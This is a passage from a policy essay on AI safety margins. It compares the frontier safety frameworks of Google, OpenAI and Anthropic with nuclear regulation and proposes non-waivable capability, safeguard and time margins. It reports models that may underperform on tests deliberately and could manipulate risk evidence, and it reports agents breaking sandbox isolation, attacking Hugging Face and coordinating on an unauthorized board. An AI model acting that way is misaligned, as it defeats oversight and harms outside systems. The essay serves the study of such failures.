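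Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes a buffer but does not quantify it. Version 3.1, the newest that Google DeepMind listed in July, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each level, which a model should cross if it might reach the critical level before the next assessment.

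Google's framework links the buffer to time, which Anthropic's fixed multiple did not. Suppose models gain 3 points a month on some test and the next assessment is four months away. The alert threshold should then be at least 12 points below the critical level. If the rate of progress doubles, it should be at least 24 points below, which seems hard to describe as only "marginally" earlier. Google says it may adjust the thresholds or test more often if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate.

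When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and draws up a response plan, usually with additional safeguards. The alert alone does not prevent a release. Google treats a model as acceptable if its assessment indicates that the model has reached neither a critical level nor a lower "tracked" level, which concerns less severe harm.

Google can also update the alert threshold, presumably by moving it closer to the critical level, if it judges both that the risks remain acceptable and that the model's abilities remain far from that level. Without the second condition, Google could shrink the buffer solely because it judged the risks acceptable.

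The buffer has had some effect in practice. In an analysis of Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), ConductAtlas notes that the model had extra cybersecurity tests because its predecessor had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The card treats any model below an alert threshold as having an acceptable safety profile. This makes the margin pass or fail, so a reader cannot tell a model just below the threshold from one far below it.

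Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses how testers drew out the model's abilities and whether the model might recognize a test and underperform on purpose. Failing to draw out a model's full abilities, or deliberate underperformance by the model, could make it look further from a threshold than it is, so both are among the uncertainties in assessment that Measure 4.1 expects a margin to cover.

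### When nobody can rule a threshold out

A company can also build in a margin by deciding what to do when test results are unclear. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. For example, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompts may later reveal more ability.

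OpenAI applied this approach in August 2026 to its unreleased model Astra. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests and expert opinion, it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

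OpenAI acted while its evaluations were still preliminary, because it lacked evidence that the model was below the threshold. The burden of proof was the opposite at Davis-Besse, where the NRC's staff thought they needed proof of a leak to enforce the rule against leakage. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test the model.

The size of this kind of margin depends on how sure a company has to be before it rules a threshold out. Suppose tests leave a 20 percent chance that a model has reached a threshold. A company that must be 95 percent sure the model is below the threshold would strengthen its safeguards, while a company that does so only when it thinks the threshold has probably been reached would not. OpenAI's framework sets no such percentage and relies on "holistic judgment". It also describes the practice as something OpenAI has done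 "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than a promise to do it every time.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research ability, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Instead of relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work. Its policy at the time required a case of this kind only for models that had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic in effect applied part of the stricter standard early.

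Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. One current threshold includes some of this caution, since a model reaches it when it is merely "plausible" that the model could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. At that point, however, Anthropic itself commits mainly to describing the model's abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its reports.

Google places a model at a tracked level when it "cannot rule out" that the model, without extra safeguards, would significantly undermine human control. Models at this level get periodic risk assessments. But Google can still find the risk acceptable without relying on safeguards against misbehavior if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make its capabilities dangerous.

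### Clauses that relax a safeguard

All three companies allow themselves to accept weaker protection in response to competitors' actions. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". When it published its newer governance framework, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

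When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. Google also recommends a level of security against theft for each critical capability level, but may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It may also waive the recommended security level if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

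Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed requirements. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a study by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it may argue that the risk it adds is small compared with the risk other developers already create.

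Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. But the policy requires both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision in which this argument plays a major role. Anthropic also promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it promises to match their safety.

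Comparisons with competitors have no real equivalent in Regulatory Guide 1.174. A nuclear plant's owner cannot justify giving up a margin by pointing to a thinner one at another plant. Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose existing models create a 1 percent yearly chance of some disaster, and ten companies each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points. Each company can truthfully call its own addition small, but together they have doubled the risk. The NRC addresses this by tracking the cumulative effect of changes at each plant. An AI company can count its own releases, but it does not control or fully know what the other nine are doing.

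### State laws in the United States

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both the European Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI says the document serves as its "Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, setting out how it manages, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Its commitment to "appropriate safety margins" is therefore also part of its California framework, although OpenAI does not say that the law requires margins. OpenAI lists the international standard ISO 42001 and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, among the document's influences, but does not attribute its margins to either.

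Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in separate documents, so the lack of a buffer in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not show whether it has committed to one under the law.

GovAI credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic had dropped the only numerical buffer among these frameworks by the time the Commission published its Code in 2025, so the drafters had an example of a company that had tried to set a numerical buffer and found that it could not measure one.

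### How independent the AI provisions are

The AI provisions differ in all three senses of independence: in decision, in evidence and in definition.

| Provision | In decision | In evidence | In definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Code, Measure 4.1 | Only if the company writes criteria that a good risk estimate cannot offset | Partly, because the decision draws on both ability tests and risk estimates | Partly, because tiers describe abilities but may also include risk estimates |
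| Anthropic's sixfold buffer, 2023–2024 | Largely, because the policy promised a pause if safeguards were not ready | Yes, as it called for tests of ability | Yes, as a multiple of effective compute |
| Anthropic's current thresholds | No, because the company weighs risks against benefits | Partly, because it combines ability tests with a wider risk analysis | Mostly, because the thresholds describe abilities or their effects |
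| Google's alert thresholds | No, because an alert leads to a review and does not block release | Mostly, because Google relies on ability tests and expert assessment | Mostly, because they depend on abilities and the speed of progress |
| OpenAI's treatment of thresholds it cannot rule out | Partly, because it triggers stronger safeguards, but release depends on the remaining risk | Mostly, because OpenAI relies on ability tests and expert opinion | Mostly, although the cyber tiers also include risk estimates |

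AI companies define most of their limits by what a model can do and test for those abilities directly, but they base the final decision on overall risk. Regulatory Guide 1.174 does almost the reverse. It doesn't let the decision rest on risk alone, but it lets a risk estimate influence what the margin is measured against.

Their evidence is also less independent than the table suggests, because the risk estimate relies on the same capability tests. A model that deliberately underperforms on those tests will seem both further from the threshold and less likely to cause harm. Nuclear analyses also share inputs, but steel does not change its behavior when inspected. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, they might be able to manipulate the evidence.

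An AI company can also override a margin with less evidence than a nuclear owner needs. The owner has to calculate a frequency, and reviewers can check each term of the calculation. An AI company that wants to release a model can rely on its own favorable judgment. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and at Anthropic the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

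## Whether AI governance should require non-waivable margins

An AI company can override its own margin because most current provisions treat the margin as part of a single decision about overall risk. A rule modeled on Regulatory Guide 1.174 would separate the two. A company could deploy a model only if

R ≤ R_max, and M₁ ≥ m₁, M₂ ≥ m₂ and M₃ ≥ m₃

Here R is the estimated yearly risk and R_max is the risk target. M₁, M₂ and M₃ are three margins the company has measured, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the smallest values the rule allows. A model fails if it misses any of the four conditions, however low R is. The company could still argue that a margin is larger than it first appeared, but only with evidence about the margin itself.

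"Deploy" has to cover any use of a model, whether by customers or by the company's own staff. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that AI companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where regulators cannot see them. Testing would need separate rules, because a company can't measure the margins without running the model.

### Three candidate margins

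The capability margin is the distance between a model's score on a set of dangerous tasks and the capability threshold. It has to cover anything that could make the model more capable than its score suggests, such as weak testing, chance variation in a limited set of tasks, and tools that users develop later. For these reasons, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, want companies to set thresholds conservatively. If a company would otherwise set its threshold at the ability of a human expert, they suggest setting it about halfway there, especially if the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. They also suggest that a company could compare the threshold with the upper end of the uncertainty range for the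 model's score instead of the average.

The safeguard margin is the protection that remains when one safeguard fails. Strictly speaking, this is defense in depth, but a regulator could measure it as a margin by having the company switch off each safeguard in turn and show how far the rate of successful misuse stays below a limit.

This matters because safeguards can fail together. Suppose two filters each miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. But suppose a tenth of the requests that beat one filter exploit a weakness that the other shares. The share that gets past both is then

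0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900, nearly eleven times as many.

The time margin is the time left before models reach the next capability threshold, minus the time the company needs to prepare safeguards for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would take. If this length is now H, doubles every D months, and has to reach H* at the threshold, the time left is

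t = D × log₂(H*/H)

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated D at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. A threshold at four times the present length would be 16 months away on the first estimate and 9.4 months away on the second. A company that needs a year to prepare would be ready four months early on the first estimate and almost three months late on the second.

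### A model two points below its threshold

Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that someone uses its model for a catastrophic cyberattack, and it estimates the chance at 1 in 100,000. The model completes 58 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the threshold for stronger safeguards is 60 percent. But on the company's earlier models, testers typically raised the score by 10 points by finding better prompts or giving the model more time. Adding those 10 points brings the score to 68 percent, which is above the threshold, so the model fails the margin requirement even though its estimated risk is within the limit.

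The model would be hard to clear even without the 10-point margin. On a test of 1,000 tasks, a score of 58 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance variation alone. The one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound is therefore 60.6 percent, just over the 60 percent threshold. The company would need about 1,650 tasks to show with 95 percent confidence that a model scoring 58 percent is below the threshold.

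The risk estimate looks better than it should because it depends on the same test. Suppose that, with the present safeguards, the yearly risk is 10⁻⁵ if the model is below the threshold and 10⁻³ if it is above. If p is the chance that it is above, then

R = (1 − p) × 10⁻⁵ + p × 10⁻³

The company's figure of 1 in 100,000 assumes that p is zero. If p is 50 percent, R is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the limit. The model no longer meets the risk limit once p is above about 9 percent.

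A careful analyst would include p, and the model might then fail the risk test as well. But a company that wanted to release the model could set p at 5 percent and pass. Reviewers couldn't check that number, just as they can't check the chance of a serious error in a nuclear risk assessment. The margin test relies on how many points better testing added to earlier models' scores, which is easier to check.

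A model that failed the margin would not be banned. The company could treat it as having crossed the threshold, add the stronger safeguards, and then measure its margin from the next threshold up. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in August 2026. Or the company could do the better testing now. If that raised the score only to 59 percent, the company could argue that the usual 10-point margin is too large for this model. It could not use the 1 in 100,000 figure as a reason to skip both steps.

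In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds rather than on risk estimates when making decisions. Their reason is that tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain than estimates of the harm it will cause.

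If a model had a wide capability margin but a high risk estimate, the proposal would block it. Koessler and colleagues disagree. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide a case alone, so the company might instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. That would avoid some false alarms. But even with unreliable estimates, the proposal would mostly err on the side of caution, because a high estimate can block a model while a low one is never enough to release it.

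Koessler and colleagues also warn that a risk limit encourages companies to produce artificially low estimates. A separate margin weakens this incentive, because a low estimate alone no longer gets a model released. They also suggest splitting an estimate into stages and giving each stage to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much the model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another might estimate how much it helps them release the pathogen.

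### How fast the gaps closed in 2026

AISI measures hacking ability partly by letting models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to build. The head of AISI said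 the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

These results measure ability, not danger to the public. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", so its decision in August to strengthen safeguards before it had proof now looks justified.

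Another set of tests shows a large but less complete jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27 to 59 percent. In tests on real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

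A 10-point capability margin is meant to cover errors in measuring one model. It would be far too small to cover a jump of 32 or 49 points between models, but the company would test the next model separately before deploying it. The jumps are a better argument for a time margin. A company that judged its progress by Zero Energy would have seen GPT-5.6 Sol fail every attempt and the next model succeed every time. It would have had time to build new safeguards only if it had started while the score was still zero.

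The evidence also shows that a time margin is hard to measure. Within three months, AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend. If specialists who design tests misjudge how long those tests will last, a company's forecast needs a large allowance for error, though the same record makes it hard to say how large.

### When isolation failed

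The security incidents of 2026 are evidence about the safeguard margin. AI companies run risky tests in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate a model from other systems. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated over several days on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, each in a separate sandbox, according to a summary by Greenblatt, one of the investigators (Greenblatt 2026).

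A safety analysis that treated those sandboxes as 1,200 separate barriers would have been badly wrong, because agents in different sandboxes could share what they learned. The number of barriers is therefore weak evidence of a safeguard margin unless the company has also checked for connections between them.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake. Their usual cyber safeguards were also off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

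All four isolation failures in the 481 million transcripts occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The affected tests had no barrier at all. Someone relying on the overall failure rate might have concluded that isolation was almost perfect, but checking each test's connections could have revealed the problem before it started.

The incidents don't show that isolation is useless. In its own review, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic found that models had taken advantage of several configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. Where it had used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach unauthorized outside resources. It has since added a monitor that blocks attempted escapes and alerts a person. The mistakes did not lead to harm elsewhere, which is how layered protection should work.

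A rule that applied only to deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or Anthropic's four incidents, because all of them happened during tests. To prevent similar failures, a regulator would need to require a safeguard margin for dangerous tests too. For example, a company might have to show that a test would stay isolated even if one network setting were wrong.

### Limits without codes or physics

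AI has no engineering codes or physical limits that define "sufficient safety margins." In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus in the field and warn that new AI safety practices often depart from established risk management. If a legislature copied the NRC's phrase into an AI law, officials would have to enforce it without a written standard for what counts as sufficient.

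A regulator could instead start with a record of past errors. If better testing raised the scores of a company's last four models by 6, 9, 10 and 15 points, the regulator might require a margin of 15. Four models are a small sample, and the fifth might gain 25 points, but the margin would at least be based on evidence, and the regulator could revise it as the evidence improved. Raman and colleagues defend this kind of start and call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that lean toward safety when data are scarce.

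Risk targets involve choices too. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ across other industries and countries, a 100,000-fold difference.

Some critics think the nuclear comparison itself is a mistake. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the common objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private organizations do much of the research. People disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and hard to predict.

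Much of this criticism concerns weapons and treaties. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, likewise reject the parallel between AI and a nuclear arms race, partly because AI is not itself a weapon. But they want AI developers to follow the kind of safety engineering developed for nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues also compare AI with civilian power plants instead of bombs.

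Two of the complaints do count against AI margins. The first is that AI capabilities can double in five months, unlike the load on a reactor's pipes. The second is that AI has so many uses that no single measurement covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control in the way that fuel temperature covers many reactor accidents. A company would need several capability margins, and they could still miss a danger.

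Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ, since it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. In this case, a regulator can borrow the structure of the NRC's decision but has to find new evidence for the size of each margin.

### Whether test scores track danger

A difference of 10 °C is the same physical quantity anywhere on the scale, but a difference of two points on a hacking test may mean almost nothing, or it may be the two tasks that turn a series of minor intrusions into a serious attack. Danger also depends on more than the model's ability. Koessler and colleagues mention how many people want to misuse a model, how capable those people are, and how well society has prepared. They think companies that ignore the likelihood of harm may set their capability thresholds too strictly.

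Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, raise a more basic doubt about relying on tests. They study safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it did not fail during testing. An AI developer who finds no dangerous behavior just before release has much weaker evidence of safety than those decisions provide.

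A good score cannot establish safety by itself, as critics say, and the proposal does not treat it as proof. A score above the adjusted threshold stops a model, while a score below it satisfies only one of four conditions. Critics who distrust the test have a reason to want a larger margin, unless the score has almost no connection with danger. In that case, a larger margin would only add burden, and the company should replace the test.

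Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case should adapt to the system and its setting. They warn against "paper safety", in which people use a document to approve a decision they have already made. Staff could treat a required margin the same way, by searching for a version of the test on which the model scores 49 percent. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima, where safety problems persisted despite formal compliance because people overlooked uncomfortable information. A margin requirement is therefore more useful if reviewers can choose some of the tests and see every result, including failures.

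### Safeguards with the same weakness

A company may count several safeguards when a single method can defeat all of them. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous cyber requests more reliably and added more monitoring of users it considers high risk. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in one safeguard, the model's refusals.

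The effect on the whole system depends on which requests still get past the model. If a monitor independently caught nine in ten of those, fewer than 1 in 100 requests would get past both, but if the disguises that fooled the model also fooled the monitor, the figure would still be 8.5 percent. Switching off one safeguard at a time would not reveal this overlap, so a company would also have to let skilled attackers try to defeat all the safeguards at once.

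Raman and colleagues propose that some thresholds should ignore safeguards because they are easy to get around. The case for this is strong when a company publishes a model's weights, since other people can then remove the safeguards by further training. It is weaker for a model that stays on the company's own computers, where the company can watch for misuse and withdraw access. If a regulator ignored safeguards for these models too, a company would gain nothing under the rule by improving them, and no highly capable model could pass.

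### Who sets the threshold

A strict rule about margins does little if the company sets the threshold and chooses the tasks. The imaginary company could raise its threshold from 60 percent to 80, and a model with an adjusted score of 68 would pass with 12 points to spare. It could also keep the threshold at 60 and choose harder tasks, so that the same model scored 35.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who believed that a technical expert's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. By that standard, a company could report that its model scored 58 percent, but elected representatives or a regulator would decide what score was too high. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk limits.

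Companies know far more about their models than regulators do, so a regulator would probably still need their help. Fixing the threshold and the tests before the company knows the results would partly solve this. Koessler and colleagues make a similar argument for risk limits, which prevent a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company could still propose a new threshold, but it would apply to the next model, not the one that had just failed.

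Companies already allow themselves to compare their models with rivals' models, and these comparisons can also loosen a threshold. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" because each release raises the baseline for the next. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it may block the release of a model that adds little to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

### The cost of waiting

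Stopping a model has drawbacks, including for safety. People who defend computer networks need strong models to find and repair flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that AI companies' models had been refusing requests from many defenders. OpenAI gave selected defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol days after announcing that it would delay Astra.

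A delay also protects people only while attackers lack an equally capable model. AISI reported in 2026 that models with public weights were closer to the leading models than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It could not say whether they would match the most recent jumps in capability. Suppose a company holds a model back for eight months, and a free model with the same ability appears after five. For the last three months, the delay keeps the company's model from defenders even though attackers can use the free one.

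This is a good argument against long delays that achieve nothing else, but it is weaker against a delay that gives a company time to add safeguards or repeat a test. The company could also give defenders early access under tighter controls, with a separate safeguard margin for that use. Short pauses are clearly possible, since Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and security tests after its incidents.

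A larger margin lets fewer dangerous models through but stops more harmless ones, so a regulator has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other. A ten-point margin might be reasonable where a mistake could cause thousands of deaths, but excessive where the likely harm is a wave of petty fraud. This is a reason to limit non-waivable margins to the most severe harms.

### An absolute rule, an outside waiver or a reporting duty

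A legislature could write the requirement in at least three ways.

| Design | Who can excuse a failed margin | What happens to the model that scored 58 percent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | Nobody | The company must add stronger safeguards or show that the margin is large enough | A badly chosen threshold stays in force until someone changes the rule |
| Outside waiver | An independent body, with written reasons | The company may ask for an exception, but not because its risk estimate is low | The body needs expertise, access and time, and may give in to pressure |
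| Reporting duty | The company | The company may deploy the model after reporting the shortfall | A failed margin blocks nothing |

An absolute rule is the hardest kind to avoid through argument, because companies have no reason to spend months negotiating and officials can't weaken the standard for a favored firm. But it depends heavily on the judgment of the people who write it. If they choose a test that turns out to have little to do with danger, the rule could keep a useful model from defenders during an attack. Companies that expected no exceptions would also fight harder for thresholds that are easy to meet while the rule was being written.

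Letting an outside body waive the margin allows for mistakes in the rule. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar possibility for risk limits, in which a regulator could veto a decision or would have to approve it. For the margin to remain non-waivable, the outside body would have to ignore a low risk estimate, but it could consider other evidence. A company might show that a flaw in the test had inflated its model's score, or that hospitals needed the model to repair a weakness that criminals were already exploiting.

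The body would need to work quickly. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026, before its release, and the investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI, so narrow checks are possible within about a week. According to The Decoder's report on METR's proposals, a full investigation of misbehavior could take weeks or months and would require deep access to a company's systems. Tests also become less useful over time, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

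A regulator independent of the company can still make bad decisions, as the NRC's handling of Davis-Besse showed. The NRC explained its decision a year late, and an AI regulator could at least avoid that delay by publishing its reasons before a waiver took effect, leaving out details that would help attackers.

A reporting duty does not create a non-waivable margin, because the company can excuse itself from meeting the margin. But if the reports contain numbers, regulators would know after a few years how often companies fell short, how many points improved testing usually added, and whether models with thin margins caused more trouble. They would need that information to choose a sensible minimum. However, they would collect it while companies deployed the models in question, which is hard to defend if one mistake could be catastrophic.

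The three margins do not all need the same design. A regulator could check a capability score within days and let an outside body grant exceptions. For the most dangerous uses, it could make one part of the safeguard margin absolute, so that no single failure could cause a catastrophe. The time margin is better suited to a reporting duty for now, because forecasts of AI progress are too unreliable to support a fixed requirement.
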